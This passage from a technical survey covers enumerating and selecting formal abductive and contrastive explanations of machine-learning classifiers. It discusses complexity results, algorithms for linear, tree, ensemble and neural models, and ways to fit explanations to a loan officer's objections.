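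No algorithm can shorten this list. An officer who read one explanation a minute for eight hours a day would need about 735 working days to finish it, and an officer who objected to one particular check would still have 167,960 explanations that don't include it. The time to compute the next explanation and the number of explanations are therefore separate problems and need to be measured separately.

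Theorists do this with several kinds of guarantee, all of which use polynomial bounds. These bounds grow like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube, instead of doubling with each added feature. *A Complexity Theory for Hard Enumeration Problems* (Creignou, Kröll and colleagues, 2016) defines the first two guarantees in the table below, and de Colnet and Marquis also use the third. Here $n$ is the size of the model and instance, $k$ is the number of explanations so far and $N$ is the number in the complete list.

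| Guarantee | What has a polynomial bound | What the officer can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial delay | each wait, including the wait to learn that none is left, in terms of $n$ | the same limit for the hundredth explanation as for the second |
| Incremental polynomial time | each wait, in terms of $n$ and $k$ | waits that may lengthen as the list grows |
| Output-polynomial time | the total time, in terms of $n$ and $N$ | possibly nothing until the whole list is ready |

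Theorists call the officer's request for a new explanation, or for proof that none is left, the "another solution" problem. For explanations that are easy to check, solving this problem in polynomial time is equivalent to enumerating the explanations in incremental polynomial time. A method that solves the problem can enumerate explanations by adding each new one to the list and running again. Conversely, a method that enumerates in incremental polynomial time can produce $k + 1$ explanations, at least one of which is missing from any list of $k$.

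### Linear and naive Bayes classifiers

Linear classifiers, such as the one in the loan example, have the strongest of these guarantees. The method that Marques-Silva and colleagues published in 2020 needs no solver. For each feature $i$, it calculates $\delta_i$, the amount the score would fall if that feature changed to its worst possible value. If $\Gamma$ is the margin by which the applicant clears the threshold, a set $\mathcal{P}$ is sufficient when

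$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{P}} \delta_i \geq \sum_{i=1}^{m} \delta_i - \Gamma$$

(If the score must be strictly above the threshold, ">" replaces "≥".) In the loan example, the $\delta_i$ are the weights 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the margin is 8 − 5 = 3. The weights in a sufficient set must therefore total at least 8 − 3 = 5.

The method finds the first explanation by sorting the features from the largest $\delta_i$ to the smallest and adding them in that order until it reaches the required total. This greedy procedure gives an explanation of the smallest possible size, because no other choice of the same number of features has a larger total.

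The method finds the rest by going back and skipping features. It stops following a branch once the total is high enough or the remaining features can't raise it enough.

| Income (3) | No defaults (2) | Employment (2) | Savings (1) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | take | – | – | 5, first explanation |
| take | skip | take | – | 5, second explanation |
| take | skip | skip | – | 3, with only 1 available: abandon |
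| skip | take | take | take | 5, third explanation |
| skip | take | take | skip | 4, with nothing available: abandon |
| skip | take | skip | – | 2, with only 1 available: abandon |
| skip | skip | – | – | 0, with only 3 available: abandon |

The order of the features ensures that every set the method reports is minimal. The last feature it takes has the smallest $\delta_i$ in the set, and the total was too low without it. Removing any other feature would lower the total by at least as much.

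Every branch that passes the check on the remaining features contains at least one explanation, which keeps the waits between explanations short. After sorting, each wait is at most proportional to the number of features. Sorting takes time proportional to $m \log m$, so the method has log-linear delay.

The same method works for naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate the probability of each class by multiplying a probability for each feature value. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Marques-Silva and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts whether a listener is young or old from which of four radio stations the person likes. For one listener it predicts "young", and the four values of $\delta_i$ are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49. A sufficient set needs a total above 12.26. The first two features total 12.33, so they are an explanation. Without the first feature,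 the other three total only 8.39, and without the second, the other three total 8.92, so there is no second explanation.

They also trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 datasets and asked for up to a million explanations for each of 94,174 instances. They found about 29,200 explanations per instance on average. Each instance took an average of 0.23 seconds, or about eight millionths of a second per explanation, and none took more than 12 seconds. At that rate, the full list for the 21 checks would take about three seconds.

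An alternative is to translate the whole classifier into a decision diagram and then read the explanations from it. STEP, a tool that does this, translated only nine of the 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. For those nine, it took 4 to 20 times as long as the new method to list the explanations, not counting translation time. Computing time is therefore not a good reason to stop at one explanation for linear and naive Bayes classifiers.

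### Monotonic classifiers

Finding one explanation is also fast for monotonic classifiers, because it takes only two runs of the classifier per feature. In an example from the 2021 paper by Marques-Silva and colleagues, the classifier gives an A to a student with 10 in a quiz, 10 in an exam, 5 for homework and 0 for an optional project. Changing the quiz mark could lower the grade to C, and changing the exam mark could lower it to E. With those two marks fixed, the grade stays at A whatever the homework and project marks are, so the explanation is "quiz and exam".

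The first two tests also show that there is no second explanation. One freed the quiz mark and the other freed the exam mark, each with the other three marks held fixed. The three fixed marks were not sufficient in either test, so every explanation must include both the quiz and the exam.

For longer lists, the same paper shows that deciding whether a monotonic classifier with $m$ features has at least $\lfloor m/2 \rfloor + 1$ explanations for a prediction is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists. If none does, even output-polynomial enumeration is impossible for monotonic classifiers in general. An output-polynomial method would have to finish within a known polynomial time limit whenever there were at most $m/2$ explanations, so exceeding that limit would prove that there were more.

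A classifier built from a logic puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. The puzzle has 50 true/false variables, and the classifier has two features for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". The classifier approves if both features for at least one variable are present, or if the features present satisfy all the puzzle's conditions. Adding features can never turn an approval into a rejection, so the classifier is monotonic.

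Suppose an applicant has all 100 features. Each of the 50 pairs is an explanation, as long as no single feature solves the puzzle. Any other explanation has at most one feature from each pair, which makes it a solution, so finding a 51st explanation means solving the puzzle. There are $2^{50}$, or about a quadrillion, ways to free one feature from each pair, one for each way of assigning "true" or "false" to all the variables.

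Few banks would use such a classifier, and a worst-case result doesn't show how often real models are this difficult. In the 2021 experiments with car and diabetes data, choosing what to test next added almost nothing to the running time.

### Decision trees and diagrams

A sufficiency test is easy for a decision tree. The method ignores branches that contradict the held features and checks whether the remaining branches can still lead to another class. The loan classifier can take the form of a tree with seven leaves, four of which are refusals:

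| Path to a refusal | Facts that differ from the applicant |
|---|---|
| high income, past defaults, short employment | no defaults, employment |
| no high income, past defaults | income, no defaults |
| no high income, no defaults, short employment | income, employment |
| no high income, no defaults, long employment, no savings | income, savings |

The sets in the second column are the contrastive explanations. Other trees may also yield larger sets that a method has to discard, but a tree cannot have more contrastive explanations than leaves of other classes. By duality, the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, so a method can find them without using the tree again.

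Nobody knows whether the minimal hitting sets of a collection of sets can be listed in output-polynomial time, and the question has been open for decades. Mathematicians call the collection a hypergraph and its minimal hitting sets "minimal transversals". De Colnet and Marquis prove that an output-polynomial method for enumerating abductive explanations would settle the question, whether it worked for decision trees or for ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs). OBDDs resemble decision trees, except that branches can merge and every path tests features in the same order. Their result is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness, because an output-polynomial method may exist.

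The best general bound is close to polynomial. In 1996, Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan showed how to check in time $s^{o(\log s)}$ whether a list of minimal hitting sets is complete, where $s$ is the combined size of the original collection and the list. This running time is quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows, but more slowly than the logarithm of $s$. Vladimir Gurvich and Khachiyan extended the approach in 1999, and de Colnet and Marquis note that it can enumerate the explanations of a decision tree.

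Gurvich and Khachiyan's method requires a test that each set either passes or fails, and a set that passes must still pass when elements are added. Sufficiency meets the second condition for every classifier. So for any model with a fast sufficiency test, the method can list the abductive and contrastive explanations together in quasi-polynomial time relative to the length of the combined list.

The combined list may be much longer than the officer asked for. If the 50-variable puzzle has no solution, the prediction has 50 abductive explanations and about a quadrillion contrastive ones. An OBDD can have this problem too, because merging branches lets a small diagram contain a huge number of paths. A tree doesn't have this problem because the number of leaves limits the number of contrastive explanations.

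De Colnet and Marquis have a more encouraging result about a model's prime implicants, the minimal conditions that guarantee approval for anyone who meets them. Their method lists these in incremental polynomial time for OBDDs and some more general circuits. It works because a part of the circuit never has more prime implicants than the whole, so the work done on the parts isn't wasted. When the conditions must match one instance, however, a part can have more than the whole. In one example, an instance has two explanations in one part of a diagram but only one in the full diagram. A tool could list every condition for approval and show the officer the ones that fit the applicant, but it might have to go through a great many that don't.

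The terminology in their paper can be confusing. They call the explanations discussed here "sufficient reasons" and use "subset-minimal abductive explanations" for an older concept, in which only features from a chosen list may appear. Finding even one subset-minimal abductive explanation of a decision tree is NP-hard, whereas a single sufficient reason is easy to find.

### Tree ensembles and neural networks

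For models that combine many trees, such as random forests and XGBoost, even one sufficiency test may be hard, and enumeration requires many. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that the test is coNP-complete for ensembles of decision trees and of linear models. It is also coNP-complete for a single neural network. One counterexample shows that a set is not sufficient, but there is no known proof of sufficiency that is always short and easy to check.

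The number of trees affects running time more than their size does. With $k$ trees of at most $\ell$ leaves each, a method can check every combination of leaves in time that grows roughly as $\ell^k$. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have a billion combinations, while 50 trees with eight leaves each have about $10^{45}$. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend using fewer, deeper trees when explanations are a priority.

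Adding a second linear model is enough to make the test hard. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Roughly speaking, one linear model can check that a total is at least the target and another that it is at most the target, so the two agree only when the total is exactly right. The classifier that needed microseconds per explanation therefore becomes hard to explain when it shares the decision with a second linear model. However, this result depends on weights with many digits. With small whole-number weights, such as those in the loan example, a method can keep track of every possible pair of totals.

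These results describe the worst case, and the study does not time any explanations. Practice can be very different, since in 2020 a solver finished the complete lists for XGBoost models with 50 trees per class. We can't tell from the theory how large an ensemble or a neural network can become before a second or third explanation takes too long.

For large inputs, the sufficiency tests can take up most of the running time. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so the basic procedure needs 784 tests for one explanation. If each test took one second, the first explanation would take 13 minutes, and if each took ten seconds, over two hours. A second explanation could take nearly twice as long. A better way to choose the next set to test would not help much if the tests were this slow.

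### Cheaper tests that prove less

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the cost by weakening what an explanation guarantees. The table applies them to the loan example.

| Guarantee | Explanations | How many hold for every possible applicant |
|---|---|---|
| every possible applicant | income, no defaults; income, employment; no defaults, employment, savings | 3 of 3 |
| a sample with two refused applicants, described below | income, no defaults; income, employment; no defaults, savings; employment, savings | 2 of 4 |
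| at least 75% of possible applicants who match on the listed facts | income; no defaults, employment; no defaults, savings; employment, savings | 0 of 4 |
| applicants who differ in at most one fact | the empty set | 0 of 1 |
| applicants who differ in at most two facts | the same three as in the first row | 3 of 3 |

The second row uses a sample of known decisions instead of the whole input space. Suppose the sample contains only two refused applicants. One has neither high income nor savings, and the other has past defaults and short employment. A set of facts about the applicant counts as sufficient if neither of these people shares all of them. "Savings and no defaults" passes this test, although it is worth only 3 points.

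Sampling makes the test easy for any model. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) notes that testing a set takes time proportional to $mn$, where $n$ is now the number of cases in the sample. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, find a complete abductive explanation in the same time, whereas an earlier method took time proportional to $m^2n$. With 50 features and 100,000 cases, their method takes about five million basic steps instead of 250 million. It also doesn't need access to the model's internals, which may contain sensitive data.

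Each case with a different decision gives at most one contrastive explanation, so these are quick to list. The number of abductive explanations can still be exponential. Twenty refused applicants who each differ from the approved one in a separate pair of facts would produce $2^{20}$, or over a million, abductive explanations.

A larger sample can also overturn an explanation. In one example from Marques-Silva and colleagues' 2025 paper, the first of four features is sufficient by itself in a sample of seven cases, but not when the sample includes all sixteen possible inputs.

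*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) describes the basic guarantee of these methods as local consistency within the dataset. In the loan sample, "no defaults and savings" can explain the approval, while "no high income" explains the first refusal. A new applicant with no defaults, some savings and no high income would match both explanations. Marques-Silva found the same fault in unproven explanations of bank loans, although here the officer at least knows which cases the proof covers.

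A second approach requires the prediction to stay the same with at least a chosen probability. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies this approach as a way to shorten formal explanations. In the loan example, high income alone meets a 75% threshold, although one in four possible applicants with high income would be refused.

A shorter explanation can be harder to compute. For classifiers expressed as general logical circuits, Izza and colleagues cite a proof that finding the smallest explanation is far harder than an NP-complete problem. They have faster methods for finding explanations from which no single feature can be removed. These methods take polynomial time for decision trees, while for naive Bayes classifiers the time also depends on the size of the numbers in the model.

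However, removing one feature at a time no longer guarantees a minimal explanation. Suppose two documents each name one of three bank branches, all equally likely, and a classifier approves when both name branch A or neither does. For this applicant, both name branch A. Holding both documents fixed guarantees approval. Holding only one fixed gives a 1/3 probability of approval, because the other document must also name branch A. Holding neither fixed gives 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9. With a threshold of 1/2, a method that starts with both documents can't remove either, even though removing both would keep the probability above the threshold.

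Adding a feature can therefore make an acceptable set unacceptable. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, identify this as a central reason why probabilistic explanations are hard to compute. Finding one from which no group of features can be removed is NP-hard even for a decision tree. They show that the problem is easier for explanations of a model's average behaviour over all inputs, but these don't explain why the model approved a particular applicant.

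The quick test for a second explanation and the duality behind the enumeration algorithm both assume that adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. A probabilistic method may give the officer a shorter first explanation, but because it can violate this assumption, it may lose the usual way of finding another after a rejection and of proving when none is left.

Another option is to consider only inputs close to the instance. A set $\mathcal{X}$ is then sufficient if

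$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{v}\| \leq \varepsilon \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in \mathcal{X}} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the greatest distance allowed. This suits neural networks because tools already exist for checking whether small changes to an input can alter a network's prediction. Holding some of the features turns such a check into a sufficiency test.

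A sufficient set still stays sufficient when features are added, so enumeration works as before, but the results depend heavily on the distance. If only one of the loan applicant's facts may change, the approval is certain, so the explanation is empty. If two may change, the explanations are the same as for the whole input space, because every contrastive explanation has two features. An officer can't interpret a list of these explanations without knowing the distance and why someone chose it.

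For an officer who wants a list of alternatives, samples and distance limits are usually better than probabilistic guarantees. A method can still prove that its list is complete for the cases it covers. But if the officer's objection concerns an unusual applicant, the answer may be among the cases the method ignored.

### What researchers would need to measure

We can't tell from average times for complete lists whether enumeration is too slow to be useful. Experimenters would need to record the wait for each successive explanation, including the longest, and the time to prove that none is left. They should also count the instances that run out of time.

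Timing the sufficiency tests separately from the search for the next set to test would show how much each adds to the wait. If one test on a bank's neural network takes several minutes, even a second explanation may be impractical. If the tests are fast but the search slows down after 50 explanations, the officer can still have the first 50. The experiment should also count the contrastive explanations that the algorithm finds along the way, since finding them takes time too.

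The models should be ones that organisations use, with all their features rather than a selection like the ten words per email in the Spambase experiment. Researchers could then increase the number of trees, the size of the network and the number of features one at a time to see which makes the waits longer.

Finally, someone would have to observe how many explanations decision makers request. If loan officers nearly always stop after three, enumeration would only need to produce the second and third quickly, even if the hundredth is slow.

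## Choosing the next explanation to fit the objection

Complete enumeration eventually reaches every explanation, so a loan officer who keeps asking will see a suitable one if one exists. However, the next proven alternative may not address the officer's objection. Suppose the officer objects to the first of the 21 equally weighted checks in the earlier example. The method for linear classifiers lists all 184,756 explanations that contain that check before any that leave it out. The computer can list them in about a second and a half, but nobody could read them all. A SAT solver has no such fixed order, but its clauses only require the next explanation to drop one earlier feature, so ten of the eleven checks could be the same.

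*On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2022) argues that the quality of an explanation often depends on who receives it, so a tool should model that person's preferences and compute only the explanations that fit them. Iser, in *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery*, agrees that researchers have neglected selection, but argues that a formal explanation shouldn't be judged by whether it agrees with someone's beliefs. If a proven explanation conflicts with a belief, so does the model being explained. An officer can reasonably ask for an explanation that doesn't mention income, but the tool shouldn't choose one just because it sounds right to the officer.

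### Leaving a feature out

The request "Do not rely on income" is easy to handle because it takes only one sufficiency test. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) prove in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* that an explanation without a given feature exists exactly when all the other features together are sufficient. In the loan example, the other three features total 5, which is enough. None of the three can be dropped, so the new explanation is "no defaults, employment and savings". If the test had failed, every explanation would have contained income, which would make it a necessary feature.

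The same test works for a group of features. The officer might say "use neither income nor defaults", but no such explanation exists, because employment and savings total only 3. The failed test also produces a counterexample, an applicant with savings and long employment whom the classifier refuses because of a low income and past defaults. The officer learns that every reason for this approval includes high income or a clean record, which a second or third explanation might not have made clear.

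A tool can also identify which restriction to lift. Suppose the officer rules out income, defaults and savings, leaving only employment. Allowing income again brings the total to 5, while allowing defaults brings it to 4 and allowing savings brings it to 3. The tool can then show the officer that allowing income is the only single change that would make an explanation possible.

A developer can show the officer every explanation without income by adding a clause to the SAT solver that keeps income free in every proposal. The same algorithm then lists only explanations that leave out income, and can still prove when none is left.

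### Requiring a feature

An officer might instead say, "Show me a reason that involves savings." This can be much harder to meet than the earlier kind of request, although the two sound alike. Holding savings fixed at the start is not enough, because savings may later turn out to be unnecessary. Leaving savings until last doesn't prevent this. Suppose the procedure tries to free "no defaults", employment, income and savings, in that order. It frees "no defaults", holds employment and income, and then frees savings, which leaves "income and employment" as the reason.

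The tool has to find a set of features that is sufficient for the decision with savings but not without them. Huang and colleagues show that every abductive explanation inside such a set must contain savings. In the loan example, savings add one point and the threshold is 5, so the other features in the set must total exactly 4, as having no defaults and being employed do. With more features and large weights, this becomes the subset-sum problem, so finding such a set can be hard even for a linear classifier, whose explanations can be listed quickly one by one.

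The table below compares the two requests, using results from Huang and colleagues. The last column shows how much computation it takes to decide whether the feature is relevant.

| Kind of model | Is there an explanation without the feature? | Is there an explanation with it? |
|---|---|---|
| decision trees | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| naive Bayes classifiers | polynomial time | in NP |
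| monotonic classifiers | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| free binary decision diagrams | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| random forests, boosted trees, neural networks | one sufficiency test, which may itself be hard | in $\Sigma_2^P$ |

(Free binary decision diagrams are like OBDDs, except that different paths can test the features in different orders.) A problem is in NP if a correct guess is easy to check. In the class $\Sigma_2^P$, checking the guess may also be hard. With a neural network, for example, someone could guess a set of features that includes savings but would still need to prove that the set is sufficient.

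The proof for monotonic classifiers adds one feature to the logic-puzzle classifier from the previous section. A solution to the puzzle then leads to approval only if the extra feature is also present, so an explanation containing that feature exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Finding an explanation without it is easy, because the two features for any one variable form an explanation.

Decision trees are easier because the contrastive explanations come directly from the leaves. If savings appear in a contrastive explanation, a method can hold fixed savings and every feature outside that explanation, then shrink that set of features. For example, the contrastive explanation "income and savings" leads to the explanation "no defaults, employment and savings". This shortcut works for any model once an enumeration has found a contrastive explanation that includes the required feature.

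A bank that wants to know whether gender appears in any explanation of a refusal is also asking about relevance. It can check for gender directly instead of listing every explanation, although even this check may be infeasible for a large neural network.

### When the reason is too long

An officer who finds an explanation too long may want the shortest one. For a linear classifier, the greedy method already finds it. For a decision tree, finding one abductive explanation is easy, but finding a shortest one is NP-hard.

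*Impact of Weight Functions on Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees* (Bounia, Goliot and Chafik, 2023) describes how to use a MaxSAT solver for this. The solver must satisfy every hard clause and satisfies as many soft clauses as possible. Each path to the other class gives a hard clause, because an explanation must include at least one fact that blocks the path. For the loan tree, the hard clauses require at least one feature from each of the four contrastive explanations.

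The soft clauses make the solver leave out as many of the four features as it can. It can leave out at most two, so a smallest explanation has two features, such as "income and no defaults". To find other explanations of the same size, the method blocks this answer, fixes the size at two and runs the solver again.

Random forests allow a kind of explanation that takes less computation to find, called a majoritary reason. This is a set of features that guarantees the votes of enough particular trees to form a majority, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. Suppose one tree approves people with high income, a second approves people with savings and a third approves people without savings. High income alone guarantees approval, because one of the other two trees always approves too. But high income doesn't determine which one, so for an applicant with savings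 the majoritary reason is "high income and savings", even though the savings aren't needed for approval.

A greedy algorithm finds a majoritary reason in time that grows with the number of features times the size of the forest, but finding an abductive explanation of a forest is intractable in general. According to *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard et al., 2022), abductive explanations were slightly longer in practice than the greedy majoritary reasons, even though only majoritary reasons can contain unnecessary features. The abductive explanations were significantly longer than the smallest majoritary reasons, which the researchers approximated with a MaxSAT solver that can stop at any time and return its best answer so far.

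Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that smallest explanations are usually not much shorter than others. But every majoritary reason is sufficient, so a smallest abductive explanation can't be longer than a smallest majoritary one. At least for these forests, an officer who complains about length could therefore get a noticeably shorter explanation, if the solver has time to find it.

### Preferences and variety

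The shortest explanation may still be inconvenient. *On Preferred Abductive Explanations* describes four ways to represent what a person wants. They can list the features they are willing to see, state a condition the explanation must satisfy, rank features by priority, or give each feature a weight and ask for the explanation with the lowest total.

The procedure for finding one explanation can easily use a ranking by trying to free the least wanted features first. If features have numerical penalties instead, one the officer dislikes can be worth including if it replaces others that are worse. Suppose this applicant is self-employed, so verifying income takes 30 minutes. Checking for defaults takes 5 minutes, calling the employer of record takes 20, and looking at a savings statement takes 2.

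| Explanation | Number of facts | Minutes to verify |
|---|---|---|
| income, no defaults | 2 | 35 |
| income, employment | 2 | 50 |
| no defaults, employment, savings | 3 | 27 |

The longest explanation is the quickest to verify. A tool that put the shortest first would show it last.

*On Preferred Abductive Explanations* gives polynomial-time algorithms for finding preferred majoritary reasons in random forests under the first three kinds of preference. When preferences are expressed as costs, the problem is NP-hard, and the method uses a MaxSAT solver with weighted soft clauses. In the experiments, there were sometimes far fewer preferred reasons than majoritary reasons overall, so it may be possible to list all the preferred reasons even when listing every majoritary reason is not.

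Bounia and colleagues instead give higher weights to features that the person wants to see and look for the explanation with the highest total. In their example, a decision tree refuses a loan to someone who has no permanent contract, is over 50, earns less than 35,000 and failed to repay an earlier loan. Each of the three abductive explanations includes the unpaid loan and two of the other facts. One banker doesn't want to mention age, because the client can't change it. If the four facts have weights of 5, 1, 8 and 4 respectively, the explanation without age scores 17 and the others score 10 and 13. A second banker cares mainly about the unpaid loan, so it gets a weight of 10 and the other facts get 1 each. All three explanations then score 12, so this preference doesn't narrow the choice.

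Maximising a total also favours long explanations, since every extra feature adds to the score. If the officer in the main loan example gave all four features the same weight, the method would choose the explanation that uses three of them.

Bounia and colleagues tested their method on decision trees for 18 datasets, with up to 250 instances from each. For many datasets and instances, it found all the preferred explanations in under 20 seconds. However, they had no data on real users' preferences. They took the weights from SHAP, LIME and other measures, or chose them at random.

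The researchers also measured how far apart the results were under different weights. For each instance, they took the two most similar explanations from the two preferred sets and counted the features that appeared in only one of them. On data about reoffending, the average distances ranged from 0.16 to 0.5. The researchers conclude that the explanations tend to be close, but their measure makes this likely, because two preferred sets have a distance of 0 if they share even one explanation. If they share none, the distance is at least 2, because neither of two different abductive explanations can contain the other. An average of 0.5 therefore means that at least three-quarters of the instances had a shared explanation, even when one set of weights was random. One possible reason is that many instances had few explanations. The experiment doesn't show how often a preference would change which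 explanation an officer sees first.

If an officer rejects an explanation without giving a reason, a tool has no preferences to work with, but it could choose the explanation that differs most from the rejected one. After "income and no defaults", this is "no defaults, employment and savings", which drops one feature and adds two. A rule against any shared features would exclude both remaining loan explanations, so a tool should treat variety as a preference rather than a requirement.

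### Ruling out impossible applicants

As noted earlier, background knowledge can shorten explanations that guard against people who don't exist. *Eliminating The Impossible* adds this knowledge to the sufficiency test. If $\varphi$ stands for a set of rules about which inputs are possible, a set $\mathcal{X}$ is sufficient when

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\varphi(\mathbf{x}) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in \mathcal{X}} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c$$

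The solver now ignores any counterexample that breaks a rule. Each abductive explanation found without the rules either remains valid and minimal with them or can be shortened by removing features.

The researchers extracted the rules from data. Their program ignores the class and treats each feature in turn as the target to predict. A MaxSAT solver then lists short if-then rules that have no exceptions in the data, such as "if someone is a husband, they are married". Across 62 versions of 24 datasets, the researchers found an average of about 2,100 rules per dataset. Extraction took no more than 30 seconds for 59 of the 62.

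The next table shows how the rules changed the average size of the smallest explanations for boosted trees.

| Dataset | Abductive, without rules | Abductive, with rules | Contrastive, without rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Compas | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lending | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Recidivism | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

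The contrastive explanations become longer because some of the short ones describe impossible changes. In one example, changing a man's marital status from "separated" to "married" is enough to change a prediction about his income. But he is also listed as "not in family", and no married man in the data is listed that way, so the realistic explanation has to change both features.

On average, each rule held for over 99% of new cases, but with 2,000 rules that are each wrong 1% of the time, the average new case would break 20 of them. A single explanation usually depends on far fewer rules. The researchers' method identifies these by removing one rule at a time, repeating the sufficiency test and keeping the rule only if the explanation fails without it. An officer who doubts one of the remaining rules can ask for an explanation that doesn't use it. *Leveraging Association Rules for Better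 Predictions and Better Explanations* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2025) uses mined rules in the predictions of tree-based models as well as in their explanations.

Rules can also create unnecessary explanations. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* gives an example that could arise in a bank. Suppose a classifier uses only a summary flag and approves whenever it is on. The flag is on exactly when an applicant passes at least five of ten checks. If an applicant passes all ten, "the flag is on" explains the approval. But passing any five checks guarantees that the flag is on, so the rules add another 252 explanations, none of which includes the flag.

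The proposed remedy is to compare the sets of possible applicants that the explanations cover, and drop every explanation whose set lies strictly within another's. "The flag is on" covers everyone who passes any five checks, while each of the other explanations covers only those who pass a particular five, so only one of the 253 explanations remains. This method gives a far better second answer when there is one, and in this case it immediately proves that there isn't. However, Cooper and Amgoud show that finding explanations becomes much harder when a method has to compare coverage.

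### Ranges, precedents and unfamiliar terms

An officer may accept the features in an explanation but object that it is too specific. "Income is exactly 41,250" doesn't show whether 41,000 would have been enough. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2024), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, replace each exact value with a set of values $E_j$ that is as large as possible:

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{j \in \mathcal{X}} x_j \in E_j\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c$$

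The method starts with an abductive explanation and widens the range of one feature at a time, repeating the sufficiency test after each step. In one example, a student's final score is the higher of two marks, one for a project and one that combines a quiz, an exam and homework. The student gets a B, and the abductive explanation is "5 in the quiz and 8 for the project". After widening in steps of 0.2, the explanation becomes "0 to 6.6 in the quiz and 7 to 8.8 for the project".

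The order in which features are widened can affect the ranges. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 50,000, and an applicant has 40,000 in income and 30,000 in savings. Widening income first gives "income of at least 20,000 and savings of at least 30,000". Widening savings first gives "income of at least 40,000 and savings of at least 10,000". An officer who has seen a statement for only 15,000 of the savings can use the second explanation but not the first. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a way to find the most general explanation of this kind, rather than the one a particular order produces.

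Izza and colleagues tested their method on random forests of 100 trees. Widening an explanation took 7.72 seconds on average, and the slowest dataset averaged 144.48 seconds. On the German credit data, it took 4.2 seconds, but the explanations still had about 12 features because widening doesn't change which features are used. Widening therefore helps an officer who wants to know how much a value could change, but not one who objects to using the feature at all.

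Another officer might point to a precedent, such as a customer whom the classifier approved last week, and ask for a reason that applies to both people. If that customer had high income and long employment but also past defaults, only one of the three loan explanations, "income and employment", covers both. *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests* studies explanations that must cover reference cases supplied by the user. This requirement raises the complexity to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, but the algorithm was quite efficient on random forests in practice. When no explanation covers all the cases, a variant covers as many as possible.

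Finally, the explanation may use a term that the person doesn't know. In *From Explanations to Intelligible Explanations (Extended Version)*, Coste-Marquis and Marquis imagine a patient with blurred vision whose doctor suspects Marfan syndrome. The patient has never heard of it but understands "blurred vision", "myopia" and "hereditary disease". The doctor can keep the explanation and tell him everything that follows from it in terms he knows, namely that he has a hereditary disease, other than myopia, that explains his blurred vision.

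Excluding the unfamiliar term would give a worse answer. If the explanation can use only the patient's own terms, it becomes myopia, which is what he wrongly believed. A loan officer who doesn't understand a feature called "utilisation ratio" may likewise need the term translated rather than an explanation that leaves the feature out.

### Summarising the whole list

Instead of choosing among the explanations, a tool could summarise them. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) scores each feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it. If $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of all abductive explanations of a prediction, the score of feature $i$ is

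$$\text{ffa}(i) = \frac{|\{\mathcal{X} \in \mathbb{A} : i \in \mathcal{X}\}|}{|\mathbb{A}|}$$

In the loan example, income, no defaults and employment each score 2/3, and savings scores 1/3. A weighted version accounts for length by dividing each explanation's credit equally among its features. Income then scores 6/18, no defaults and employment 5/18 each, and savings 2/18.

Unlike Shapley values, the unweighted scores have an exact meaning for an officer who objects to a feature. A score of 1 means every explanation includes the feature, and a score of 0 means none does. If the score is in between, the officer can have an explanation with or without the feature.

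However, the scores don't show which features belong together. Classifiers A and B, which have the same SHAP scores, also have the same formal scores, because in both, each feature appears in one of two explanations. The scores also depend on the number of explanations of each kind. In the summary flag example, the flag appears in only one of 253 explanations and would score about 0.004, while each of the ten checks would score about 0.5. Removing the explanations with smaller coverage before counting would correct this.

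*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) notes that in practice the list of features with a score above zero is much longer than a single abductive explanation. A summary is therefore a poor response to an officer who has complained that an explanation is too long.

Exact scores also require every explanation. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) uses an algorithm that can stop whenever time runs out. It reverses the roles in the hitting-set algorithm by Ignatiev and colleagues. Each guess is a minimal hitting set of the abductive explanations found so far, which either is a contrastive explanation or leads to a new abductive one. In the loan example, the first three guesses can produce all three abductive explanations, so the estimated scores are already exact. The algorithm then needs four more guesses to find the contrastive explanations and a last attempt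 to show that the list is complete.

The estimated scores can mislead if the search for explanations stops too soon. If it has found only "income and no defaults" and "income and employment", income has a score of 1 and savings have a score of 0. An officer might conclude that every explanation needs income, when a single sufficiency test would show otherwise. For a specific objection, asking about the feature directly is therefore faster and safer than estimating its score.

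### Learning what the decision maker wants

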